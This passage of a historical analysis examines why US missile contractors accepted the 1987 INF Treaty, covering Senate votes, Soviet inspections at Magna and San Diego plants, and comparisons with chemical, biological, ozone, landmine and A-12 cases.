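The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2, with Helms and Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican, voting against. Helms had prepared more than 30 changes but saved most of them for the full Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*. Approval there required a two-thirds majority, so opponents needed 34 votes if every senator attended, and Time counted no more than a dozen. In theory, opponents could more easily pass a "killer" amendment, which needed only a simple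 majority and would force the two governments to renegotiate.

The table shows some of the attempts, with figures from newspaper reports and Voteview (1988), a database of congressional votes. In most cases the Senate voted to table the proposal, which kills it without a direct vote on its merits.

| Date in May 1988 | Proposal | Votes against | Votes for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Helms: declare the treaty invalid because Gorbachev held no government office | 91 | 6 | Voteview |
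| 20 | Symms: wait until the Soviets comply with the unratified SALT II treaty on long-range weapons | 89 | 8 | Voteview |
| 20 | Humphrey: wait until NATO has supplies for 15 days of conventional war | 73 | 8 | Voteview |
| 23 | Helms: wait until the president certifies the Soviet count of SS-20s | 81 | 13 | Voteview |
| 23 | Humphrey: wait for a treaty cutting long-range weapons | 81 | 5 | Voteview |
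| 25 | Helms: allow withdrawal if either side gave false information | 89 | 9 | Voteview |
| 27 | Specter: weaken the Senate's claim to control how presidents interpret the treaty (two votes) | 67 and 64 | 30 and 33 | Los Angeles Times |

Only the last dispute attracted a sizeable minority, and it was mainly about whether a president could change the agreed meaning of the new treaty without the Senate's consent, rather than about the missiles. The administration had tried to reinterpret the 1972 treaty on missile defences so that it could test SDI weapons. Democrats wanted to prevent any president from doing the same with the new treaty, and 20 Republicans joined them. Companies with SDI contracts had a clearer commercial interest in this dispute than in the fate of the Pershing II, since a looser reading of the 1972 treaty would have allowed more testing.

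Industry could also have objected to the treaty's effect on future weapons. Senators asked how the ban would apply to weapons using "futuristic" technology, and Shultz returned to Geneva to settle this and some inspection questions with the Soviet foreign minister. The Senate adopted the result 96 to 0 (Los Angeles Times, 1988). No company is known to have sought an exemption.

Helms eventually conceded that "the ballgame was over", and on 27 May the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Three Republicans, Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, Steve Symms of Idaho and Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, joined him in voting against it, as did one Democrat, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. Even optimistic supporters had expected about ten votes against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Biden and John Glenn of Ohio did not vote. So all six senators from Florida,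 California and Utah, where the main missile plants stood, voted in favour, including Pete Wilson of California, who had fought hard over the treaty's interpretation.

### Hopeless odds or a customer they could not offend

The companies may have kept quiet because they could not win, or because they did not want to anger their customer. They needed its goodwill on profits and procurement rules, which were among their trade association's priorities.

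There is plenty of evidence that the contractors could not have defeated the treaty. On the day it was signed, Senate Democratic leaders already expected the Senate to approve it. Stars and Stripes' *Rogers highly critical of INF treaty* (1988) reported that even Rogers predicted approval while attacking the treaty. Defeating it would not have brought in an order either. The Pentagon was the only buyer, and it had already taken the money for the missiles out of its budget requests. Congress could have restored some of the money, but NATO had stopped deploying the missiles and the president did not want them.

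Helms, Rogers and the Conservative Caucus, an activist group that paid for advertisements calling the treaty appeasement, fought on despite hopeless odds. They were defending a principle and had little to lose. A company would have weighed the small chance of success against the value of the missile, which for Martin Marietta was around 1 per cent of its sales. A campaign would have made poor business sense even if the Pentagon had been indifferent to it.

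The Pentagon could also have made a campaign against the treaty expensive for contractors through its profit rules, its choice of winner in the next competition, or the yearly split of Tomahawk orders between General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. It would have been awkward for those two companies to attack the president's treaty in the same month they won the contract for the Navy's new attack aircraft.

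Defence companies did oppose the government, their customer, when enough money was at stake, as Rockwell did over the B-1 and Martin Marietta did over the Pershing II's budget. In 1988, however, Reagan, Carlucci, the Joint Chiefs and NATO's commander all backed the treaty, so a contractor had no serving ally inside the government. This made a campaign less likely to succeed and more likely to cause offence. The companies' behaviour in 1988 therefore cannot by itself show whether they held back because they expected to lose or because they feared offending their customer.

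If hopelessness alone had silenced the contractors, they should have spoken up in the early 1980s, when the outcome was still open. General Dynamics was already refusing to discuss politics in early 1982, when nearly all of its GLCM orders were still to come, which suggests that it avoided public argument with its customer whatever the odds. This is weak evidence, because few people then expected Moscow to accept the zero option and the company may have seen no threat. Records showing that contractors helped Haig against Perle during the 1981 debate would be much stronger evidence that they were willing to fight when they could win.

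Senators from the states where the missiles were built did not depend on the Pentagon for contracts, and their voters included the workers who built them. If the companies had been hiding a serious grievance out of fear, a senator from Florida or California could have raised it for them, but none is known to have done so. Dependence on a single buyer probably explains why the companies would not have attacked the treaty in public, but the poor odds of defeating it and the small amount of business at stake better explain why nobody else took up their case.

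## What inspection and compliance cost the companies

The treaty's inspections also gave companies a possible reason to object, apart from lost sales. For up to 13 years, Soviet inspectors could watch one American missile plant around the clock and visit other sites at a few hours' notice. In the summer of 1988 they visited plants run by Hercules, General Dynamics and Martin Marietta. The fullest account is Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, parts of which the Federation of American Scientists has put online. The agency had an interest in showing that the inspections went well, so the history's few hints of trouble deserve attention.

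### The gate at Magna

Portal monitoring means stationing foreign inspectors permanently at a factory's exit to check what leaves. The United States wanted it because of the Soviet Union's Votkinsk Machine Building Plant. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, the long-range missile that Helms complained about and that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railway cars, so the Soviets could have shipped a banned SS-20 disguised as an SS-25. To rule this out, American inspectors could X-ray the railway cars and, eight times a year, look inside an opened canister.

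The United States did not assemble any permitted missile that looked like a Pershing II, so it had no equivalent of Votkinsk for the Soviets to monitor. The treaty let them monitor one former production plant instead. The two governments chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made the Pershing II's rocket motors from 1982 until June 1987. It became the only American defence plant ever to come under continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

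Hercules's spending on inspection at Magna helped its government get something it badly wanted, American inspectors at Votkinsk in Russia. Soviet negotiators accepted the exchange only in the last minutes of the talks on 24 November 1987. "They thought we were just bluffing," an American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Accept Inspection Offer, Clear Way for Pact* (1987). An executive who asked Washington to keep Soviet inspectors out of Magna would have been asking it to give up its own inspectors at Votkinsk.

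The companies seem to have had little say in the offer. Shultz would not name the plants that day because the government had yet to notify the companies and their members of Congress. One lesson Congress's auditors drew from the treaty for later agreements was that contractors should have the chance to react to proposals about their property (GAO's *Arms Control* (1991)).

Hercules employed 4,000 people at its Magna plant and made motors there for the Peacekeeper and the Navy's Trident II. Its local spokesman, Ted Olsen, told the Los Angeles Times that 75 to 80 per cent of the work was "missile oriented" (*Utah Town's Residents Are Ready for the Russians*, 1987). In the week of the signing, he did not know exactly how the inspectors would operate.

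The inspection agency and Hercules built a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres of the plant. Each week 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the fenced area, and any that could carry a Pershing II first stage had to leave by a single new road past the Soviet post. All employees and senior managers had training on the treaty and on security. The agency's director, General Roland Lajoie, praised Hercules for its cooperation after what the Federation of American Scientists calls "a difficult start".

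A team of 22 Soviet inspectors reached Utah on 2 July 1988 and began work on 5 July, after the Independence Day holiday. They could patrol the plant's fence and watch every vehicle that left, but they could not enter the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they could inspect a vehicle only if it carried a missile stage or declared cargo above an agreed size, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, and American escorts stayed with them throughout. The Soviets also chose not to install an X-ray system like the one the Americans used at Votkinsk.

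The United States built the road, and the Soviet Union had to pay for its inspectors' housing, a $1.6 million complex with a swimming pool and tennis court in the nearby town of West Jordan (Federation of American Scientists). Hercules still had to accept the fence, the checks and the inspectors, and it had no control over how long the inspectors stayed. Both countries would have lost their monitoring rights if the Soviet Union had stopped assembling missiles like the SS-25 for a year, but it did not. The last Russian team was due to leave in May 2001, when Alliant Techsystems owned the plant. An Alliant spokesman declined to comment, according to the Deseret News' *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home*.

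### Visits at short notice

For a short-notice inspection, a team of ten flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The host country had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspectors could stay for 24 hours. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*. The Soviets could choose from 31 American sites, many of them bases in Europe, so they could make an average of about six visits to each site over the 13 years.

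The treaty exempted former missile factories from these visits, though not the plants that had made launchers. Martin Marietta's Orlando factory was not among the five sites in the eastern United States that the Federation of American Scientists lists as open to inspection. The Los Angeles Times had reported that the Soviets would probably station inspectors in Orlando, but corrected itself the next day. The exemption would also have covered Convair's Kearny Mesa factory in San Diego, where the company kept building Tomahawks for the Navy.

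### Plant 19

Convair had to let Soviet inspectors into Air Force Plant 19, a 1.6-million-square-foot complex near San Diego's airport where it had built the GLCM's launch vehicles. They first came on 3 July 1988 to confirm a US declaration that the plant was free of banned equipment as of 1 June, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That visit did not count against the yearly inspection quota, but for the company it was much like a short-notice visit.

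The company said it received only four hours' notice of an inspection. For one inspection, the Pentagon telephoned at 3:30 a.m. George Roos, the Convair vice president for human resources who had planned for the visits, was in his office shortly after five, and the Soviet inspectors landed at 6:30. After an hour's briefing, they split into two or three groups and walked the plant with tape measures, clipboards and scales.

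Accounts differ on how much the inspectors could see. On the day of the inspection, an Air Force spokesman said they had "the run of the place" and could open any container big enough to hold part of a banned system. Tarpaulins covered the secret projects, and the inspectors could lift them just long enough to check that no launcher was underneath (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Snap-Check Defense Plant*). In the later Los Angeles Times report, an official of the inspection agency stressed that they could view only objects within dimensions set by the treaty. Both accounts can be true if the inspectors could walk almost anywhere but had no right to study anything too small to be a missile part or launcher.

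General Dynamics could also refuse to open a shipping box for the inspectors. In that case, two photographs of the box were taken with a Soviet-owned instant camera that only an American could operate. The photographs went into the inspection report, which left the two governments to argue about the box while the company kept it shut.

About 100 people took part in each inspection, counting the ten Soviets, their American escorts and the company's staff. Convair kept half a dozen trailers and a large tent ready in a car park, and a company cook served up to four meals a day during visits that could last more than 32 hours. The Pentagon reimbursed the company, but it is unclear whether this covered managers' time as well as food and beds.

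Roos had first thought that the inspections "could be real bad news if improperly handled". He worried that General Dynamics would be caught in the middle of a diplomatic incident. He took Russian lessons, sent staff on a course in Soviet affairs and decided to treat the inspectors as distinguished guests, so that each visit would be a "non-event". The inspectors found toothpaste, San Diego Zoo T-shirts and stamped postcards in their quarters. The cook sometimes made borscht, but the company turned down a request for vodka.

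Soviet teams had visited the plant three times by March 1990. The first visit fell on a holiday weekend, when few employees were at work, and production continued during the other two. Roos was describing his own plan and had reason to call it a success, but the inspections cannot have disrupted the plant much if it kept working with Soviet inspectors inside.

Martin Marietta's plant at Middle River, Maryland, which once made launchers for the first Pershing, did more to prepare. Before Soviet inspectors came on 4 August 1988, managers held mock inspections and briefed more than 4,000 employees on security and the treaty. The preparation took a lot of staff time for a 24-hour visit to a plant that no longer made anything the treaty banned.

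### Secrets and a contract at risk

The complaint involving the most money came from Pete Wilson, the California senator, two weeks after the signing. General Dynamics was competing for a contract to build rail launchers for a mobile version of the Peacekeeper, and wanted to build them in Buildings 1 and 2 of Plant 19. The banned launch vehicles had come from Building 3. State Department officials told Wilson that the Soviets could inspect only Building 3, but Pentagon experts believed they could inspect all three. Wilson wrote to Reagan that if the Pentagon was right, the Air Force obviously could not give the work to General Dynamics at that plant. The company's spokesman said only that if there were uncertainties, "we hope and expect they will be resolved" (Los Angeles Times' *State, Defense Depts. Differ on Soviet Plant Inspections*).

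The Pentagon's interpretation seems to have prevailed, since the inspectors moved freely around the plant the following July. Wilson had asked the president to settle the point and tell the Soviets. He had not sought the treaty's defeat, and he voted for it in May.

Others worried about spying. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* repeated a defector's story that Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants had once collected metal filings on sticky shoe soles to learn which alloys the factories used. Experts told the paper that the Soviets could gain most from stealth technology, radar and computer data, but that industrial processes and efficient plant design would also be useful. Orrin Hatch, a Utah senator, predicted that the Magna inspectors would be trained intelligence agents. They could travel up to 31 miles from their compound, and he feared for the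 defence companies within that range.

Officials, senators and outside experts gave these warnings, and no company is known to have made them in public. The paper reported that neither government wanted to raise the subject because it would have given conservatives an excuse to oppose this treaty and later ones. A contractor that raised it would have given Helms an argument against the treaty.

Exposing secrets to Soviet inspectors also threatened the companies less than it might seem. Stealth and radar designs were the government's secrets as much as theirs, and the government did much of the work of guarding them. An FBI appointee served as the inspection agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. Production methods belonged more to the companies, but Soviet factories did not compete with Convair for Navy missile contracts, so a visit to Plant 19 by an American rival would probably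 have alarmed its managers more.

### Income from the treaty

Destroying and monitoring the missiles created some work, but very little of it is known to have gone to the companies that built them. In June 1988 Hughes Technical Services, a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, won a $1.8 million contract to run the American equipment at Votkinsk and supply up to 23 of the 30 inspectors. For comparison, the Army had expected to spend about $41 million a year on Pershing procurement and research.

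The government did much of the remaining work itself. The Army crushed the first Pershing II rocket stage at its own Longhorn ammunition plant in Texas in September 1988, according to Brookings' *Destruction of a Pershing II Missile*. The inspection agency considered leasing aircraft to carry the inspectors but used Air Force planes because leasing would have cost more than $50 million a year, as Harahan recounts. The agency initially expected to need more than $120 million a year in total, so taxpayers bore most of the cost of verifying the treaty.

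Larger contracts came later, when a programme that Congress created in late 1991 to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union spent billions of dollars through contractors such as Bechtel, Parsons, URS and Raytheon (Lifflander, 2012, in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). Nobody deciding whether to fight the treaty in 1988 could have counted on that money, and none of these four companies had been a prime contractor for the banned missiles.

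### Whether easy terms kept the companies quiet

The limits on inspectors' access probably did more than reimbursement to remove a motive for resistance. General Dynamics could easily have paid for some trailers and meals three times in 20 months, but it could not have been reimbursed for losing a Peacekeeper contract. The danger was greater for Hercules because most of its work at Magna was on missiles. Inspectors inside the buildings might have made the Pentagon reluctant to place secret work there, and keeping them at the gate avoided that risk.

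The inspections ran smoothly, but that cannot explain why the companies stayed silent during the ratification debate, because the Senate voted five weeks before the first inspectors landed. In early 1988 the companies could judge only by the treaty's text, which kept the Soviets out of Magna and exempted the missile factories, and by a promise of American escorts. General Dynamics still had a real worry about Buildings 1 and 2, but a clarification or a different building might have solved it.

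Hercules had the most to put up with and the least to gain. If any contractor privately protested inspection, it was most likely Hercules in the winter of 1987–88. Its letters to the Pentagon and to Hatch's office from those months would be the place to look for an explanation of the difficult start.

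## What other bans and cancellations show about the conditions

The INF Treaty was easy on the missile companies in almost every respect, including inspection, so it cannot show by itself which of its features kept them quiet. Six conditions may have mattered:

- Low exposure: the ban removes only a small share of a company's expected sales.
- Production nearly complete: the customer has already bought most of what it planned to buy.
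- Follow-on work: the same companies have other contracts or products to replace the banned one.
- A single buyer that wants the ban: the only customer is also the government that is giving the product up.
- A rival that gives up at least as much: the ban binds competing countries or companies too, and costs them no less.
- Compliance that is checkable and paid for: outsiders can verify the ban without learning a company's secrets, and someone else bears most of the cost.

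The INF Treaty met all six conditions, though more fully for General Dynamics than for Hercules. One clear case of companies accepting a ban without a condition is enough to show that the condition isn't necessary. Four other agreements and one cancelled aircraft provide several such cases.

### Weapons that companies did not make

President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972, as Rosenberg recounts in *Allergic Reaction*. The treaty came into force in 1975. By early 1998 it had 140 members but still no formal way to monitor compliance, according to Tucker's *Strengthening the BWC* (1998).

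The US government had made these weapons in its own facilities, so the ban closed no company's production line. The United States therefore gave up a whole class of weapon without a matching concession from a rival at the outset and without any inspections. This shows that a government can accept a ban without either. It is weaker evidence about companies, because none had enough at stake to object to their absence.

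The American chemical industry took longer to reach the same position. Part of it made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By 1978 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was backing negotiations for a complete ban. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives three reasons: the companies no longer made the weapons, they wanted to help write the treaty, and they feared for their reputation after the outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam.

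The industry thus fought a weak ban when it made the weapons and supported a much stronger one once it no longer made them. Public opinion also changed in the fifty years between the two decisions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of lost sales from the effect of embarrassment. But a dispute in 1990 showed that the companies had very little money at stake by the end.

The Army was then making a new generation of nerve gas at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and needed 160,000 pounds of thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical. The only two American companies that sold it commercially, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, refused to supply it, and production stopped. Mobay could make 18 million pounds a year, so the order was less than 1 per cent of its capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Balk at Selling Nerve Gas Element to U.S* (1990). Officials considered forcing the sale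 under a 1950 law that gives the Pentagon priority in buying war supplies.

Mobay could turn the Pentagon away because it had plenty of other customers for the chemical, while Martin Marietta had no other customer for the Pershing II. Companies that depend on a single buyer follow that buyer's wishes, which helps a ban only if the buyer wants one. In 1990 the Bush administration was still buying chemical weapons while negotiating a ban on them, and the companies that did not depend on it refused to supply the program before the administration gave it up.

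### DuPont's change of position

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 is the only one of the four agreements that restricted a large commercial product. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

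DuPont spent the next twelve years resisting controls. It asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and a spokesman said that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. The company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger. Consumer companies stopped using CFCs in aerosols anyway, starting with Johnson Wax in 1975, and the government then banned most such uses. By one estimate, American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market as a result, while European companies went on selling to aerosol makers. In 1980, when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits, DuPont helped set up an industry alliance to oppose them.

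By then DuPont's chemists had identified several possible substitutes, but the company stopped paying for the research in the early 1980s. The substitutes cost more to make, and no customer would switch while CFCs were still on sale. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a teaching case from the business school INSEAD, asks why the company did not turn to innovation and public cooperation in the early 1970s. A large part of the answer is that the substitutes had no market.

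British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs in September 1986, after its own scientists had concluded that growing production would significantly damage the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the limit also suited the company commercially. The price of the two main CFCs had barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade, and big customers demanded discounts. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and fewer competitors to be able to make them. Users would accept the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But the market for substitutes would exist only if governments restricted CFCs.

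DuPont still bargained over the terms. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. Its support also depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. It had good reason to insist on this, because it had lost sales to them after the American aerosol ban. The protocol required producers to halve output by 2000.

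Accounts of what DuPont did next conflict. Smith (1998) says it lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a quick and binding agreement, and then for a stronger one. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the environmental group Greenpeace, accuses it of campaigning against effective controls even after the signing. It quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Both accounts can be right about different months. Three weeks after the letter, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. An international panel had just reported that ozone over parts of the United States and Europe had fallen by as much as 3 per cent since 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

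A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of that decision. Maxwell and Briscoe are not surprised, because they think the company had already concluded in 1986 that its commercial future lay with the substitutes.

DuPont first fought and then supported limits on the same product, CFCs. Production was growing by several per cent a year and CFCs had thousands of buyers, so a company can accept a ban even if production is not nearly complete and there is no single willing buyer. Between 1980 and 1986 the prospect of profitable follow-on work changed, but so did the science and the threat of strict American rules, which DuPont feared more than a treaty. The case therefore cannot show how DuPont would have behaved if only one of these had changed.

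The follow-on work also turned out worse than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and, in 1990, limited some of the substitutes. As with General Dynamics and the Advanced Cruise Missile, these setbacks came too late to affect the company's consent.

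### Who wrote the inspection rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993, put inspectors into private factories that had never made a weapon. Many ordinary chemicals can be turned into poison gas. For example, a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink can be made into mustard gas in one step. The United States had about 20,000 chemical plants. Compliance was the only burden on their owners, since the ban itself cost them nothing.

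The trade association dealt with this by helping to draft the treaty. In 1987 its board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty, and executives from ten large companies began meeting government officials regularly. In September 1989 companies representing about 95 per cent of the world's chemical capacity met diplomats in Canberra, and an industry group then advised the negotiators in Geneva.

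In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts even asked for wider inspections than the negotiators had planned. They proposed random visits to any plant in the world that could make the weapons or their ingredients. Most plants handling the most suspect commercial chemicals were in Western countries, so wider inspections would spread the burden to competitors. In return, the companies wanted rules to protect trade secrets. The negotiators accepted much of this, although the US government asked for a narrower scope to protect some military sites. Most commercial plants would get two to five days' notice of a routine inspection and at most two such visits a year.

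By 1997 the association had tested the rules in seven full trial inspections, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House summary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies, of which about 140 would face routine inspection. It also quoted the association's estimate that staying out would put $500 million to $600 million of trade a year at risk, because members had to restrict trade with countries that did not join. That risk gave the industry a commercial reason to want the treaty, a reason the missile makers did not have in 1988.

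Some companies still objected. Jesse Helms, who had led the fight against the INF Treaty, now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and at its hearing on 15 April 1997 he let them speak. The transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, includes these estimates:

- Dixie Chemical, a maker of specialty chemicals, put the cost of an inspection at up to $50,000.
- Sterling Chemicals expected to spend at least $200,000 to $300,000 on preparing for and managing one.
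- Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on paperwork at three refineries.

The estimates came from opponents and look high. Joseph Biden replied that the refiner might have nothing to report if it used the listed chemicals but did not make them. A Commerce Department official said that Dixie would face no inspection for at least three years, and that the government would help it keep inspectors away from sensitive equipment.

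Dixie worried more that a single inspection could reveal the temperatures, catalysts and methods used to make a product. A large company making common chemicals had few such secrets, since anyone could buy the technology, but a small specialty maker might have little else of value. Inspections therefore put a far larger share of its business at risk than they did for the large firms that dominated the association's board.

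Fred Webber, the association's president, answered with a letter supporting the treaty, which his board members had put their names to the day before. The signers included J. Virgil Waggoner of Sterling Chemicals, the company whose letter of complaint an opponent had just read out, and the head of Hercules, whose Magna plant had received Soviet inspectors in 1988. The Senate approved the treaty nine days later by 74 votes to 26.

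Chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention without a promise of compensation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the industry might want the government to compensate it for harm caused by inspectors, but that the government would have to take on this liability voluntarily. So companies can accept a ban without full reimbursement, at least when the cost to each large company is small, and a say in the rules may matter more to them.

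The drug industry's behaviour supports this. Its main trade association and the chemical associations had "repeatedly and unequivocally" asked the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Congressional Record. Yet when governments tried in the late 1990s to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, drug industry leaders strongly opposed a proposal for "clarification visits" to plants. They wrote to the president's national security adviser and two other senior officials, according to Seachrist, a reporter for the biotechnology news service BioWorld.

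In July 2001 the United States rejected the whole draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would not improve the ability to catch cheats and would put confidential business information at risk, and he denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter (USINFO 2001). A government negotiator would be expected to deny this, but he also cited national security, and the government had its own secrets to protect. Whatever their influence, the companies resisted inspection under a treaty whose ban had cost them nothing. Bad inspection terms can therefore create opposition even when a ban costs companies no sales.

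### Landmines

Companies had little to lose from a ban on antipersonnel mines, but the United States still did not join the Mine Ban Treaty. More than two-thirds of the world's countries signed the treaty, which opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, the United States first ignored the negotiations and then proposed five amendments, which the other countries rejected.

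Before the signing, Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) identified 47 American companies that had worked on the mines, most as parts suppliers. The group asked each company to give up the business permanently. Seventeen agreed, 17 refused and 13 did not reply in writing. Motorola was the first to agree, in 1996, and drew up a forty-page staff guide to keeping its components out of mines.

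The group found no company that earned a significant share of its income from mines. The largest contractor appears to have been Alliant Techsystems, which later owned the Magna plant. It won $336 million of mine contracts between 1985 and 1995, and its subsidiary Accudyne won about $150 million. Together, these contracts averaged about $44 million a year, close to what the Army had expected to spend each year on Pershing procurement and research. That average overstates the loss from a ban because it includes antitank mines, which the mine ban treaty allowed.

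Production had also stopped. The last orders, to replace mines used in the 1991 Gulf War, were complete by the end of 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more before 2004. Alliant had some follow-on work in sight, because the Pentagon had asked it to convert its Volcano system, which scatters both antipersonnel and antitank mines, to antitank mines only. Human Rights Watch later linked such purchases to a planned American moratorium on using antipersonnel mines.

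Even so, companies that were not producing mines refused to renounce them. Raytheon said it did not generally make formal promises to stay out of a business, even one it had already left. AAI, a Maryland defence firm, told the group it had no intention of making mines, then asked not to be listed among the companies that had renounced them. CAPCO of Colorado promised to support mines "as deemed necessary by our Government". Quantic Industries called the matter a political decision and wished the campaigners luck with public officials.

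These replies are consistent with contractors not wanting to oppose their customer. Companies with mainly civilian sales, such as Motorola, found it easier to renounce mines. The pattern has exceptions, since the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft renounced mines and the electronics company Vishay did not, but it resembles what happened with nerve gas.

Alliant was the only company that lobbied hard, and it opposed a different measure, the extension of a one-year moratorium on mine exports that Congress had imposed in 1992. It argued that keeping the moratorium could cost American producers $500 million to $650 million in foreign sales. Between 1985 and 1992, at least five countries had bought American scatterable antipersonnel mines worth a total of at least $24.7 million. Alliant's figure was roughly twenty times those known sales, though it was an estimate of a future market and may have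 counted antitank mines. The company that resisted was the one that expected to lose a growing business. Congress extended the moratorium anyway, and in 1997 the Clinton administration declared it permanent.

The government's own position decided the matter. Some in the military said they had no adequate alternative to the mines, and the Pentagon wanted to keep them for the defence of Korea. The industry had few reasons left to fight a ban, because it depended little on mines, had finished producing them and had replacement work, but none of this gave the government a reason to sign.

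### The A-12

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas gave up the GLCM without protest, but they fought the cancellation of the A-12, a stealthy carrier aircraft, for 23 years. They had won the A-12 contract in December 1987. The Navy planned to buy 620 and the Marine Corps 238, at close to $100 million each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A-12 Avenger II*. The full order would have been worth more than $80 billion, though a programme that expensive was unlikely to reach its planned size.

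The Navy's A-12 aircraft ran late and over budget, and on 7 January 1991 Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, cancelled it before it had flown. The Navy ended the $4.8 billion development contract for default, blaming the companies for failing to deliver, and demanded the return of $1.33 billion it had already paid. The companies sued to overturn the default finding, keep the money and recover well over $1 billion more in costs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*.

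The case went through five trials and reached the Supreme Court. It ended in January 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, each agreed to give the government $200 million in goods and services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit filed in ’91 over aircraft settled* (2014). Boeing supplied three aircraft, and General Dynamics gave a credit on a destroyer. AIN's *20-Year Legal Battle Over Canceled A-12 Ends* (2014) notes that General Dynamics had sold its warplane business to Lockheed long before but kept the A-12 liability. It was therefore fighting over money and had no prospect of building the aircraft.

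The amount of money at stake explains much of the difference from 1987. The two sides' claims in the A-12 dispute totaled more than $2.3 billion, over nine times what it would have cost to finish the Pershing II and the GLCM. The treaty took away orders the government had not yet placed, without blaming anyone. In the A-12 case, the government demanded that the companies repay money already spent, and its decision damaged their reputation with future customers.

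Dependence on the Pentagon did not stop the A-12 contractors from suing, and the Navy went on buying destroyers and aircraft from both companies. This weakens the idea that fear of the customer alone kept the missile makers quiet. But a lawsuit over a contract is an accepted way for companies to disagree with the government, and much less provocative than a public campaign against a president's treaty. The A-12 case shows that these companies would fight their customer in court when billions were at stake, but not that they would have fought it in the Senate.

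### The six cases side by side

The table simplifies each case, and some entries are matters of judgement, especially DuPont's exposure, since CFCs were a large product in their own market but only one of many for the company. The ozone column describes the situation after 1986.

| Condition | INF Treaty, 1987 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Ozone, 1987 | Chemical weapons, 1993 | Landmines, 1997 | A-12, 1991 |
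|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure | Yes | Yes, no company made them | Partly | Yes for sales, less so for secrets | Yes | No |
| Production nearly complete | Yes | No company involved | No, growing | Companies had left | Yes | No, not yet flown |
| Follow-on work | Yes | Not needed | Yes, expected | Not needed | Partly | None at the time |
| Single buyer that wants the ban | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
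| Rival gives up as much | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Yes | No, Russia and China stayed out | No |
| Checkable and paid for | Mostly | No | Partly | Checkable, partly paid for | Few checks | Companies told to repay |
| What the companies did | Kept quiet | Nothing at stake | Supported it after 12 years of opposition | Most supported it | Split, one lobbied against an export ban | Sued for 23 years |

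No condition holds in every case where companies went along with a ban. Low exposure comes closest. DuPont is the doubtful case, but it had the prospect of follow-on work. Low exposure and follow-on work seem to be alternative ways for a company to avoid expecting a large net loss. The missile makers, the chemical firms and DuPont after 1986 expected no such loss. DuPont before 1986 and the A-12 contractors expected one and fought. Alliant also fits this pattern, since it thought it was losing a large export market.

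A small loss is the best candidate for a necessary condition, but it is close to common sense, since companies usually oppose what costs them a lot. The cases show that the loss that matters is the one the company expects at the time, even if the expectation later proves wrong. They also show that the loss has to be small for the particular company, because an industry that gains on average can still include a company that loses, such as Dixie Chemical.

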